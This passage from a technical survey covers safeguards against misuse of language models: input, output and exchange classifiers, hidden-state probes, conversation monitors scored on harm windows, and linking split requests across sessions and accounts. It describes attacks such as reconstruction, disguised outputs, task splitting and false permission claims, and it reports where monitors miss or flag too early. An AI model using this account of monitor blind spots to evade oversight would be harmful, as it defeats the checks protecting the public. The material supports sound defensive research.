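A model can judge only the text it receives before it answers, which usually includes the current conversation, any attached files and the developer's instructions. In Zhou and colleagues' examples, a model trained on MOCHA helped with each step while the conversation looked harmless and refused only once the conversation became openly malicious. This protects honest users from premature refusals, but a malicious user keeps the earlier answers, so the refusal comes too late if the last step is easy to do without help.

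Someone who starts a new conversation for each step hides the earlier steps from the model. PurpCode's rule about intent emerging over several turns has no effect when the context holds only one turn, and ShallowDefend's model would be right to comply with a request to sort names. More training or longer reasoning cannot recover the missing messages, nor can a separate safeguard that reads the same text.

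## Classifiers that read the request and the answer together

A separate safeguard can still act on evidence that the chatbot has but doesn't use. Developers therefore surround the main model with classifiers, usually smaller models that score text for harm. Classifiers suit code well because they can stop the output equally easily at any line, whereas a chatbot has to break off in the middle of a function to refuse.

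Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published two versions of such a system. It built both to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the published tests did not cover malicious programs. The second version is still relevant to partial code because Anthropic designed it partly to catch harmful requests scattered in pieces through a longer text.

### Training data from written rules

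Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules on what to permit and block. Its chemistry rules, for example, permit explanations of school chemistry and block help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A model without safety training then wrote requests covering all the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers translated and reworded these examples, applied known ways of getting past safeguards, and had a model invent new ones. They also added ordinary harmless requests to limit false alarms.

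Such data could help with mismatched generalization, since a developer can easily produce the same forbidden request in many forms. For example, an office could write one rule that forbids a chatbot from printing the seating plan and another that lets it print the lunch menu, then generate examples of both as sentences and as half-written functions. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers improved as they added more kinds of rewording, but they did not report on unfinished code.

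Their system had an input classifier that judged the request and an output classifier that judged the answer as the model wrote it. After each token, the output classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful and stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold. Unlike a refusal, this kind of check does not depend on the answer's first few words. However, it cannot take back text the user has already received, and even a short delay in stopping matters with code. A fault in an early version let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which is enough for a small function.

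The researchers invited 405 people to test an early version by looking for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on most forbidden questions in a field. A universal jailbreak removes the need to find a new method for every step of a long process, and someone who has to do that will probably fail at some step. If each step had an independent 60% chance of a full answer, a person would get full answers to all ten steps of a process only 0.6% of the time.

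About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total and could earn up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports answered all ten test questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But this version refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, so it could not have served as a product. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty on the first-generation system found one universal jailbreak.

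### Why separate filters miss scattered and disguised content

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed in the two-classifier design. In what Anthropic calls reconstruction attacks, a user splits harmful information into pieces that look harmless, and the model puts them back together. In output obfuscation, the model disguises its answer so that it looks harmless when read without the request.

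Suppose the guest of honour and the office chatbot agree to call each table by the name of a flower. The chatbot then writes a list that pairs guests with flowers, which would look like a florist's notes to an output classifier. If the request was also scattered through a long document, the input classifier would find no passage that asked for a seating plan. The evidence is in how the request and the answer fit together, but each classifier reads only one of them. Both scores would therefore be low, and adding them would not help.

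This differs from a split request because the whole aim is present in one exchange. The user has changed the form of the request but not its scope, so a better reading of the exchange can reveal the purpose.

Disguise also makes the model less useful to the attacker, though defenders can't rely on the size of the loss. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that combined scattering with disguise. Cunningham and colleagues worry that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

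### The exchange classifier

An exchange classifier judges a model's answer together with the request that produced it. Anthropic's version first scores the request alone, then scores each new batch of tokens as the model writes, in the context of the conversation so far. In the flower example, its input would include both the agreement about names and the list that uses them.

Another reason a classifier that reads both the request and the answer may catch scattered requests is that the model often has to write out the reassembled request, or something close to it, before answering. Cunningham and colleagues found that this text often resembled the ciphers their input classifier had already learned to block. They gave that classifier the answer as well as the request, with no special training for the new task.

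The drawback was that the safeguard needed 50% more computation, because the larger input classifier replaced the smaller model that the earlier system used to check answers.

### A cheap first stage

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a compute-intensive classifier on all of them is wasteful. A cascade first uses a classifier that needs little computing power, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. The first stage can raise many false alarms, since a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal. But it must not miss harmful exchanges, because the second stage checks only what the first one flags.

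In Anthropic's first cascade, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the stronger second-stage one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If the strong classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so any further large saving had to come from reducing the compute it used.

The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. A newer, more efficient version of the strong classifier accounted for a threefold reduction by itself, so the cascade contributed less than a twofold reduction.

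### Probes that reuse the model's own computations

The main model already computes hidden states for every token it reads or writes. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that takes those numbers as its input, so it does not have to process the text again. At token *t*, it calculates

*p*ₜ = σ(*W*ᵀψₜ + *b*)

The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state ψₜ by its learned weight in *W*, adds the results, and then adds a learned constant *b*. The resulting score, *z*ₜ, is called a logit. The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the logit into a probability, so a logit of 0 means 50% and a logit of 3 means about 95%.

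Cunningham and colleagues changed the usual training in two ways. The first was to average the logits over the latest *M* tokens:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / *M*, where m = *M*

Averaging the logits prevents one odd token from stopping an answer. If four successive logits are −4, −4, 6 and −4, the third alone could stop the answer, but their average is −1.5. The researchers used a 16-token window in training and, in operation, a running average that gives recent tokens more weight.

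The second change deals with exchanges that start harmlessly. Two programs might share their first ten lines, after which one prints the seating plan and the other the lunch menu. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, so ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on the shared lines, although nothing in them is harmful. The researchers therefore gave the error at each token a weight of

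*w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ / τ)

where the sum runs over all scored positions *s*, and τ controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. With τ = 1 and only two positions, scored −4 and 2, the first would receive 0.25% of the weight and the second 99.75%. The probe can then rate the shared lines as harmless at almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm.

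A probe takes very little computation to run. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that it needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. On roughly 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, their best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the lightweight classifier from the first cascade and almost as well as the strong one.

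The probe and the strong classifier also made different mistakes. Their scores on attacks agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, so each could correct some of the other's errors. The final system runs the probe on all traffic, and when the probe's score passes a threshold, the strong classifier scores the exchange too. The system then combines the two logits:

*z*final = 0.55 × *z*probe + 0.45 × *z*classifier

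Suppose the system blocks an exchange when the combined score is above 0, a threshold invented for this example. If the probe gives a logit of 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25 and the answer continues. If the classifier gives −1 instead, the score is 0.65 and the system stops the answer.

It is unclear how well a probe would work on code, because Chua and colleagues found low harmfulness readings for harmful requests rewritten as code. A probe trained on harmful and harmless programs might detect a signal that their measure missed.

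### Results of the attack tests

Anthropic paid outside testers to attack each version of the system, with a maximum payment of between $25,000 and $35,000 depending on the round. The testers tried to get the system to answer eight forbidden questions. An answer counted as a success if it contained at least half as many of the expected details as an unprotected model's answer. Cunningham and colleagues called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

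| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost relative to the first row | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

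Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, down from the 23.7% overhead that Sharma and colleagues reported for the 2025 version.

The evidence for better protection is weaker because the counts are small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but if they occurred at random, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first system, which makes a real improvement more likely.

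The tests also changed between rounds. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward and gave testers sample questions with marking guides. The systems also protected different models, so it is hard to attribute a difference in rates to the classifiers alone, though better-prepared testers should have made the newer systems look worse.

Four attacks on the old design got answers to all eight questions at the required level, as did one attack on the exchange classifier. Nobody achieved this against the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Expert testers outside the paid programme used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks for the version of the cascade without a probe. Cunningham and colleagues do not say whether those experts also attacked the final version.

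### How many ordinary requests the system blocks

Anthropic describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% in the 2025 version to 0.05% in the new one as a drop of 87%, but the two rates measure different things.

The 0.38% is the increase in refusals over an unguarded model. Sharma and colleagues measured it on 5,000 conversations, so it represents 19 extra refusals, and the classifiers in that test covered only chemical weapons. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new system flagged, including any harmful queries it was right to flag. It comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on the scores. The rules in that deployment covered all four kinds of weapon.

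With broader rules like those of the new system, the 2025 classifiers had a false positive rate of about 1.74%, or 17,400 per million, so the improvement would look even larger from that starting point. Cunningham and colleagues' own copy of the two-classifier design is a closer comparison. It refused 0.073% of real traffic, or 730 requests per million, while the new system refused 500 per million, about 32% fewer. Even these two rates may come from periods of different length, since the paper mentions the first week of deployment in one place and a full month in another.

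The copy's low rate suggests that much of the improvement since 2025 did not come from judging requests and answers together. Developers can reduce refusals in any design by raising the blocking threshold, at the risk of missing more attacks. The plain exchange classifier and the first cascade refused less traffic than the final system.

Of every million queries, the final system's probe would send about 55,000 to the second stage, which would flag about 500. Those 500 are unlikely to be spread evenly among users. Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. A similar system for malicious code would probably produce most of its false positives among people who defend computer systems.

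### OpenAI's topic classifier and reasoning monitor

OpenAI uses a two-stage design for computer security, described in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). A fast classifier first checks whether the content concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a second model reasons about where the answer falls in a written list of threats, and the result determines whether the user may receive the answer.

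Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of harm, whereas OpenAI's checks the topic. A topic classifier should send a calm, professional request about an attack to the stronger model as readily as a crude one, leaving the difficult judgment to that model. It would also send along harmless questions from students defending a network. It is weakest against requests that do not appear to concern security, such as a request to sort a list, because the stronger model does not check them.

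The reasoning stage is too demanding to run on everything. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a public model of this kind, it warned that the model could take a lot of time and computing power, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples could still be more accurate. The advantage of a reasoning model is that it works directly from a written policy.

Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-5 already had a two-stage monitor for biology in 2025. For the models described in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI added classifiers that work on the model's hidden states, much as Anthropic's probe does. In higher-risk uses, a suspicious pattern pauses the answer for a second check, after which it either resumes or stops. The pause makes it less likely that users keep the harmful part of an answer.

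The card also gives the monitor's recall, the share of harmful test examples that it flagged:

| What the monitor checked | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Answer | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

If all three rows cover the same examples, checking requests and answers together gained 5.1 percentage points over checking answers alone in biology, but only 0.8 in cybersecurity. The monitor missed about one in five harmful cybersecurity examples, although OpenAI had chosen the examples to be difficult. The card gives no false positive rate with these figures, so we can't tell from them whether OpenAI's monitor is better or worse than Anthropic's. According to the card, the stricter safeguards on OpenAI's largest GPT-5.6 model can inconvenience harmless users, who can retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

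The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested these safeguards. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. Its testers had advantages that ordinary attackers lack, including the exact wording of the policy and live access to the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI worked to close the gaps they reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust to jailbreaks, but gives no recall figures for the monitor.

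### Harm outside the rules or the conversation

These systems cover only the fields their developers choose. Anthropic's weapons classifiers aren't designed to stop a program that steals passwords, so the model's own training or other safeguards would have to do it. Anthropic could write a new constitution for malicious code, but harmful requests would be harder to tell from legitimate ones. Few people have an honest reason to ask for help making a chemical weapon, while administrators and intruders may need the same file-copying routine.

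An exchange classifier can use earlier turns of the same conversation, which might help it detect a request split over several messages. The testers in 2025 tried dividing harmful tasks into innocent-looking parts, but neither of Anthropic's papers gives a separate success rate for this. Monitors of long agent runs address split requests more directly.

An exchange classifier cannot read requests made in another conversation. OpenAI also acts against accounts that its monitors flag repeatedly, but a monitor would have no reason to flag a request to sort names followed by a correct answer.

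## Monitors that follow a whole conversation

A request to sort names is easier to assess when the monitor also has the earlier requests. If an agent is doing the work, the record also includes its tool calls, such as commands to open a file or send a message, and their results. This record grows with every step, and the monitor needs enough of it to avoid interrupting legitimate work but has to stop a harmful task before it does damage.

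Pramod and colleagues at the University of Oxford designed their benchmark to measure whether monitors detect misuse and whether they detect it at the right time.

### What a monitor reads, when it judges and how it scores

Their framework defines a monitor by three choices. Its view is the part of the conversation it reads. Its cadence is the set of messages after which it gives a judgment. Its scoring function turns what it has read into a suspicion score, here from 1 to 10.

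A developer also sets a threshold θ, and the monitor raises a flag when a score reaches it. If σₜ is the score at message *t*, and *C* is the set of messages the monitor judges, the first flag comes at

*t*\* = min{*t* in *C* : σₜ ≥ θ}

If no score reaches θ, there is no flag.

Four of the designs that they tested show how the choices can vary. The names in the table are descriptive labels.

| Monitor | What it reads | When it judges | What it scores |
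|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message | The agent's latest message | After each agent message | How harmful the agent's action is |
| Intent | The whole conversation so far | After every message | How malicious the tasks are when taken together |
| Action | The whole conversation so far | After each agent message | How malicious the agent's latest action is |
| Quotation | The first request, and suspicious quotations that another model call picks from the whole conversation | After each agent message | How suspicious the quotations are |

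The single-message monitor is stateless, and the other three are stateful.

### The harm window

Most earlier tests asked only whether a monitor flagged a harmful conversation at some point. Pramod and colleagues define a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it carries out the overall goal:

*W* = [*E*, *O*exec]

Here *E* is the message in which the agent first commits to a harmful action, usually by announcing what it will do next. *O*exec is the tool call that carries out the goal. The window depends on the agent's messages because a user's request does no harm until the agent acts on it.

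One of their conversations has 72 messages, numbered 0 to 71. The agent first commits to a harmful step at message 25, commits to the final goal at message 67 and carries it out at message 68, so the harm window runs from 25 to 68. A first flag at message 1 is too early because nothing harmful has begun. One at message 25 counts because the monitor can still prevent every harmful step, but one at message 71 is too late. This window is unusually long compared with the median of 10 messages for split requests.

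The interval metric gives a monitor one point if its first flag falls inside the window and none otherwise. The average score over all harmful conversations is the share that the monitor flags at the right time. Later flags do not count, because in a real service the first one would already have stopped the agent.

### How the benchmark works

The benchmark has about 6,200 conversations. Pramod and colleagues took 582 harmful tasks, each already split into 3 to 13 requests, from a published collection, along with 583 harmless tasks split the same way. A language model, Gemma 4 26B, acted as the agent and simulated the results of its tool calls. A second version of each harmful conversation has unrelated harmless requests mixed in.

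Another 1,644 conversations are matched refusals. Each copies a harmful conversation up to the point where the agent declines to continue. The remaining 2,828 involve prompt injection. The agent obeys the planted instruction in 1,881 of them and ignores it in the rest.

The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations, 14 that prompt general language models and three that use ready-made guard models. They ran all 14 prompts on Gemma and on Qwen3.6 27B, and the three simplest designs on up to eight more models.

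### High AUC and poor timing

Pramod and colleagues first measured how well each monitor separates harmful conversations from harmless ones, using the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A conversation's score is the highest score of any of its messages, so the position of that message in the conversation doesn't affect the AUC.

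The table shows the results for split requests with Gemma as the monitor. The "flagged" column gives the share of harmful conversations that a monitor flagged at any point while flagging at most 10% of the harmless ones.

| Monitor | AUC | Flagged | First flag in harm window, best threshold | First flag in harm window, threshold set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 32.7% |
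| Intent | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 3.5% |
| Action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 26.0% |
| Quotation | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 35.9% |

The action monitor ranked a harmful conversation above a harmless one about 95% of the time, yet its first flag fell inside the harm window in fewer than half of the harmful conversations. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a harmful conversation has ten messages, with a harm window from message 6 to message 9, and a monitor gives the messages these scores:

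1, 5, 6, 6, 7, 9, 9, 10, 10, 9

If the scores in every harmless conversation stay at 4 or below, the monitor separates harmless from harmful conversations perfectly. But with a threshold of 5, it raises its first flag at message 2, four messages too early. Raising the threshold to 8 moves that flag to message 6, inside the window. The monitor would then miss any harmful conversation whose scores never exceed 7, so a developer may have to accept weaker detection to get better timing.

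The last two columns differ in how the researchers chose the threshold. For the first, they used the threshold that gave the best timing on the test conversations themselves, which a company could not do. For the second, they set it using a separate tenth of the harmless conversations and averaged the results over 500 random splits. On that fairer comparison, the single-message monitor had better timing than the action monitor, although it had no record of earlier messages. With Qwen3.6 as the monitor, the action monitor was slightly ahead, at 39.5% to 36.4%, in a single test with a threshold set in advance.

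Memory helps a monitor recognise misuse. The intent monitor had a higher AUC than the single-message monitor on all nine models that ran both, by 0.033 to 0.089. Whether memory improves timing is much less certain.

Mixing in unrelated harmless requests made little difference. With Gemma, the share of harmful conversations flagged fell by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the monitor, and the AUC changed by at most 0.012. The true effect may be larger, because the mixed conversations average 42 messages while the harmless comparison conversations average 28, and a longer conversation gives a monitor more chances to raise a flag. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) found a similar link between length and harm in one of its evaluations, and offers a test set that controls for it.

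### Why first flags come early

Almost all the badly timed flags came before the harm window. The intent monitor flagged too early partly because it also judges the user's messages. It often flagged the request that the agent was about to accept, one message before the agent committed to anything. When the researchers counted only its scores on the agent's messages, its best result rose from 16.6% to 41.0%, close to the action monitor's. The interval metric is strict here, since a company might be happy to stop a harmful task at the request.

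Other flags came even earlier. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them and found that 18 fell on preparation, such as drafting something the agent would use later. Their definition of harm deliberately excludes preparation. Two more fell on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late. Only one was a mistake. The interval scores therefore understate how often the monitors' flags had a real basis.

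Monitors do better when harm begins suddenly. In the prompt injection conversations, where the harm window is usually two messages long, the action monitor's first flag fell inside the window 94.9% of the time. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on coding agents that behave normally until one marked step. A monitor built on GPT-4.1-mini caught 95.4% of the harmful runs, and 89% of those detections came at the marked step or within the next three. Split requests are harder to flag at the right moment, probably because the agent's work becomes suspicious gradually.

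The same study shows that detection rates can be misleading. A filter with 847 fixed patterns caught 86.1% of the harmful runs, but only 23% of its detections came within that period, about what random timing would give. It mostly reacted to ordinary code from before anything had gone wrong, and it also flagged 77.8% of the harmless runs. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) similarly warns that a classifier checking an answer as the model writes it can score well by reacting to an unsafe request or to suspicious early words.

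The effect of an early flag depends on how the monitor responds. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) describes a monitor that can do nothing, probe the user's intent, steer the answer or refuse. With such a monitor, a flag on preparation could lead to a question about what the work is for, which would be only a small inconvenience to an honest user.

### Conversations that end in a refusal

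The matched refusals test whether a monitor responds to what the agent does or to how harmful the conversation sounds. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, the action monitor on Gemma still flagged 47% of the conversations and the intent monitor about 95%. The action monitor raised all of its flags during the preparation, before the refusal. The intent monitor also rated the refusal itself as suspicious, with an average score of 9.3 out of 10. A refusal to help with fraud suggests that someone was attempting it.

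Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent did no harm. A company looking for abusive users might disagree, since the user was pursuing a harmful aim. But if human reviewers have limited time, reviewing conversations that the agent handled correctly leaves them less time for those it didn't.

What a monitor scores matters even more with prompt injection, where every conversation contains the planted instruction, including those where the agent ignores it. Both monitors read the whole conversation, but the intent monitor's AUC was 0.521, barely better than guessing, while the action monitor's was 0.985.

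### What more context buys and what it costs

A monitor can do worse when it has more to read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that checks a coding agent's risky actions before they run, in place of human approval. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. When Anthropic added those, the monitor did worse on a test of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic's engineers think a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less opportunity to justify its actions. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

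Unlike the monitors in the Oxford benchmark, this one mainly checks whether the user authorised an action. Someone who splits a harmful task has asked for every step, so the attack would often pass this check. A monitor for split requests has to judge the user's purpose as well.

Reading more also takes more computation. In a conversation of 30 equally long messages, a single-message monitor reads 30 messages in total, while one that rereads everything after each message reads 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465, over fifteen times as many. A monitor can reduce this by judging only the agent's messages, or by reusing earlier computations, as Anthropic's monitor does between its two stages.

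The monitors still worked fairly well with a small model. With a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, the action monitor had an AUC of 0.901 on the ordinary split conversations, and the intent monitor had 0.941. Pramod and colleagues also tried four prompts with and without step-by-step reasoning, and found that reasoning greatly lengthened the output for little or no gain in AUC. On Qwen3.6, it multiplied the length of the monitor's output by between 38 and 113 and slightly lowered the AUC every time. On Gemma, it raised the AUC by 0.013 to 0.036, with a similar increase in output.

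A monitor that can block an action has to finish before the action runs, so the user has to wait for it. *AERIC* (2026) reduces the delay by reading the main model's hidden states as it writes. This added 2.34% to the average response time in a test on 63 harmful prompts, which did not involve long agent runs. A company can avoid the delay by reviewing conversations afterwards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026) reports that OpenAI reviews its internal coding agents' work within 30 minutes after they finish. Such a review can help a company investigate and improve its safeguards, but it comes too late to prevent harm in that conversation.

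OpenAI's internal monitor also receives nearly everything, including users' messages, the agent's private reasoning, tool calls and tool results, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. A company may accept this for its own staff, but a customer's tool results can contain unpublished code, passwords or medical records. Anthropic leaves out tool results for other reasons, but doing so also reduces the amount of private material its monitor handles. Monitoring a single conversation requires keeping a record only until it ends, whereas comparing different conversations requires keeping records for longer.

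If a person reads each flagged conversation, false alarms add to the loss of privacy. The monitors mostly could not meet false-alarm limits stricter than the benchmark's 10%. Pramod and colleagues tried a 2% limit for the single-message, intent and action monitors on Gemma, against both split requests and prompt injection. In five of the six combinations of monitor and attack, no threshold met the 2% limit, because the monitor gave its maximum score to too many harmless conversations.

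Judging more often creates more opportunities for error. Anthropic's monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's staff. If the errors were independent, a session with 100 such calls would have about a 33% chance of at least one wrong block. Anthropic makes these errors less disruptive by telling the agent why it was blocked and letting it try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user takes over. The monitor also missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, compared with 6.6% for its fast first stage alone, so the low false positive rate came with some loss of safety.

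### Simulated conversations and uncertain labels

The single-message monitor's AUC of 0.904 is surprisingly high for split requests. If no message revealed anything about the aim, a monitor that read one message at a time should do little better than guess. Many of the benchmark's conversations must therefore contain steps that look harmful on their own, partly because harmful tasks often involve smaller harms. The way the researchers produced the conversations may also have contributed.

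Gemma wrote every agent message in the split conversations. The researchers gave it the user's overall goal so that it would interpret ambiguous requests correctly, and as a result it sometimes acted on the goal before the user asked. An agent that received only the separate requests might have written less revealing messages, giving a monitor less evidence.

Pramod and colleagues checked for such a leak by regenerating 50 harmful conversations without showing Gemma the goal. The intent monitor flagged 40 of them, compared with 42 before. But in 34 of those 40, the monitor first flagged a user message, and the user messages were identical in both versions. The check therefore provides little evidence about monitors that judge the agent's actions, which are the most likely to benefit from a leak.

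Gemma also invented the tool results. A real search might return nothing useful and a real command might fail, but a model that knows the goal can invent whatever result the next step needs. If Gemma invented results differently for harmful and harmless tasks, monitors could have detected that difference. Testing other models as monitors does not remove the problem, because they all read the same conversations.

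The edges of the harm window are uncertain too. Claude Opus 5 chose the first harmful commitment in each split conversation, but it found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 conversations that were supposed to be harmful. The researchers left those out of the timing results but kept them in the AUC. A model from another company labelled 40 conversations and chose the same message in 27. Most of the disagreements were about whether an action was harmful, not where it occurred. An error of a few messages can change the result considerably. Allowing flags up to four messages before the window raised the quotation monitor's best score from 49.5% to 63.3%.

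The benchmark's conversations are also fixed in advance, so it does not measure how well a monitor would cope if a user saw the agent stop and then reworded the next request or started over.

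## Linking requests across sessions and accounts

A monitor that tracks a single conversation has no record of what the user asked in earlier ones, and a user who opens a new account also avoids any record tied to the old one. To detect a task split this way, a safeguard has to link the separate requests.

### Split tasks in real misuse

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which attackers used its coding agent, Claude Code, against thirty targets worldwide. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes how software outside Claude divided the operation into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic later uncovered the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. It could search its own records for this evidence, but they would not include work the attackers did with other tools.

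Brown and colleagues use the case to illustrate misuse spread over many accounts. But an earlier paper from the same group, *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025), points out that Anthropic did not specify how the activity was distributed across identities. The case shows that attackers split tasks across sessions and that a provider can connect the sessions afterwards, though it is weak evidence about accounts with no visible connection.

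The earlier paper also describes a case that OpenAI reported in February 2025, in which people used its models at each step of applying for jobs under false identities. A request for a cover letter is ordinary, so OpenAI could recognise the fraud only by looking at many requests together.

Talos, Cisco's security research group, studied misuse in August 2026 by collecting prompt logs that malicious users had failed to remove. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor leave these logs on the computers where they run. The logs can show someone switching between models from different companies, which no single provider could observe. But people who gave up after a refusal probably left less to study, so the logs are a poor guide to how often safeguards work.

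Talos found that splitting risky work across sessions and files got past safeguards, but so did much simpler approaches. Often a user only had to claim to own the equipment or have permission, and the model complied without asking for proof. In one case a model objected repeatedly once the purpose became clear, but it had already supplied a working tool. An attacker who can succeed with an unsupported claim has little reason to split a task, and linking requests would not stop models from accepting such claims.

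### Keeping a record for each account

The most direct way to link requests is to keep a record for each account. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues built Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD) to test safeguards of this kind. They assume that the attacker has a weak model that does not refuse and access to a strong model that does. The defender can link all of a user's requests to one account, even across sessions.

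They measure uplift as

Δ = *r*attack − *r*weak

where *r*attack is the share of harmful questions that the attacker answers correctly with the strong model's help, and *r*weak is the share that the weak model answers correctly alone.

This measure needs questions that the weak model cannot answer and the strong model refuses to answer. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from an existing test of dangerous knowledge, then kept a question only if three strong models agreed on the answer, a safety-trained Claude model refused it, and weak models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. About one candidate in a hundred passed. The paper gives the number of candidates as 4,800 in one place and 7,500 in another. The final sets have 50 questions on biology and 15 on computer security. The researchers treated the answer that the three strong models agreed on as correct, so a mistake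 shared by all three would count as the right answer.

When asked the biology questions directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly because it refused nearly all of them. When the weak model divided the questions and combined GPT-5's replies, up to 50.6% of the final answers were correct. GPT-5 added roughly 26 percentage points, less than the difference between those scores, because the weak model alone did about as well as guessing. The questions are multiple-choice, and guessing would give 25% with four options.

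The uplift was smaller for computer security. Brown and colleagues attribute this partly to the models refusing those questions less often when asked directly. The result is also imprecise because there were only 15 questions, so each answer changes the score by almost 7 points.

A guard model that judged one request at a time could not reliably tell parts of forbidden questions from parts of permitted ones (AUC 0.60). Training it on examples raised the AUC to 0.76.

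The proposed safeguard stores, for each user, the 30 requests that the guard model rated most suspicious. When a new request arrives, a language model reads this list and judges whether the user is pursuing something harmful. If so, the service refuses that user's further requests.

Sending many harmless requests pushes harmful ones off a list of the most recent requests more easily than off a list of the most suspicious ones. Suppose the guest of honour sends the office chatbot 400 requests, and four of them, spread evenly, concern the seating plan. The latest 30 requests would include, on average, 0.3 of those four. The 30 most suspicious would include all four, provided that no more than 26 harmless requests looked more suspicious.

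With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users with a stored list. But at a threshold that caught 90% of harmful users, only 13% to 19% of the flagged users were harmful. The paper lists the remaining 81% to 87% as a false positive rate, but that is the share of flags that were wrong, not the share of harmless users a company would lock out.

### Grouping requests from different accounts

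If someone splits requests across several accounts, a separate record for each account won't show them together. The monitor that Brown and colleagues built in 2026 therefore compares requests from all accounts. It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts get similar numbers.

The monitor gives each new request a suspicion score and an embedding. It then adds the request to the cluster with the closest average embedding, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough. If the request is very suspicious, or its cluster contains several moderately suspicious requests from different sessions, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to block the new one. Comparing a request with cluster averages takes far less computation than comparing it with every earlier request, so the monitor adds almost no delay for about 99%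 of traffic.

To test the monitor, the researchers divided exercises from hacking competitions among agents on separate accounts and hid them in harmless traffic. The monitor caught these tasks about 30% earlier than one that checked each conversation separately, but its advantage narrowed as the harmless traffic grew. Even the larger tests had only 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and harmful conversations would probably be much rarer on a real service.

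Clustering also depends on the parts of a task being similar. A request to sort names and a question about the flowers on each table might both help someone find a seat, but an ordinary embedding would place them far apart because their topics differ.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, trained a model to arrange requests by their hidden aim instead. Their safeguard receives no account names or network addresses, only a mixed stream of requests from everyone. They used contrastive learning, which adjusts embeddings so that related examples move closer together and unrelated ones move apart. For part *i* of a harmful task, training tries to reduce

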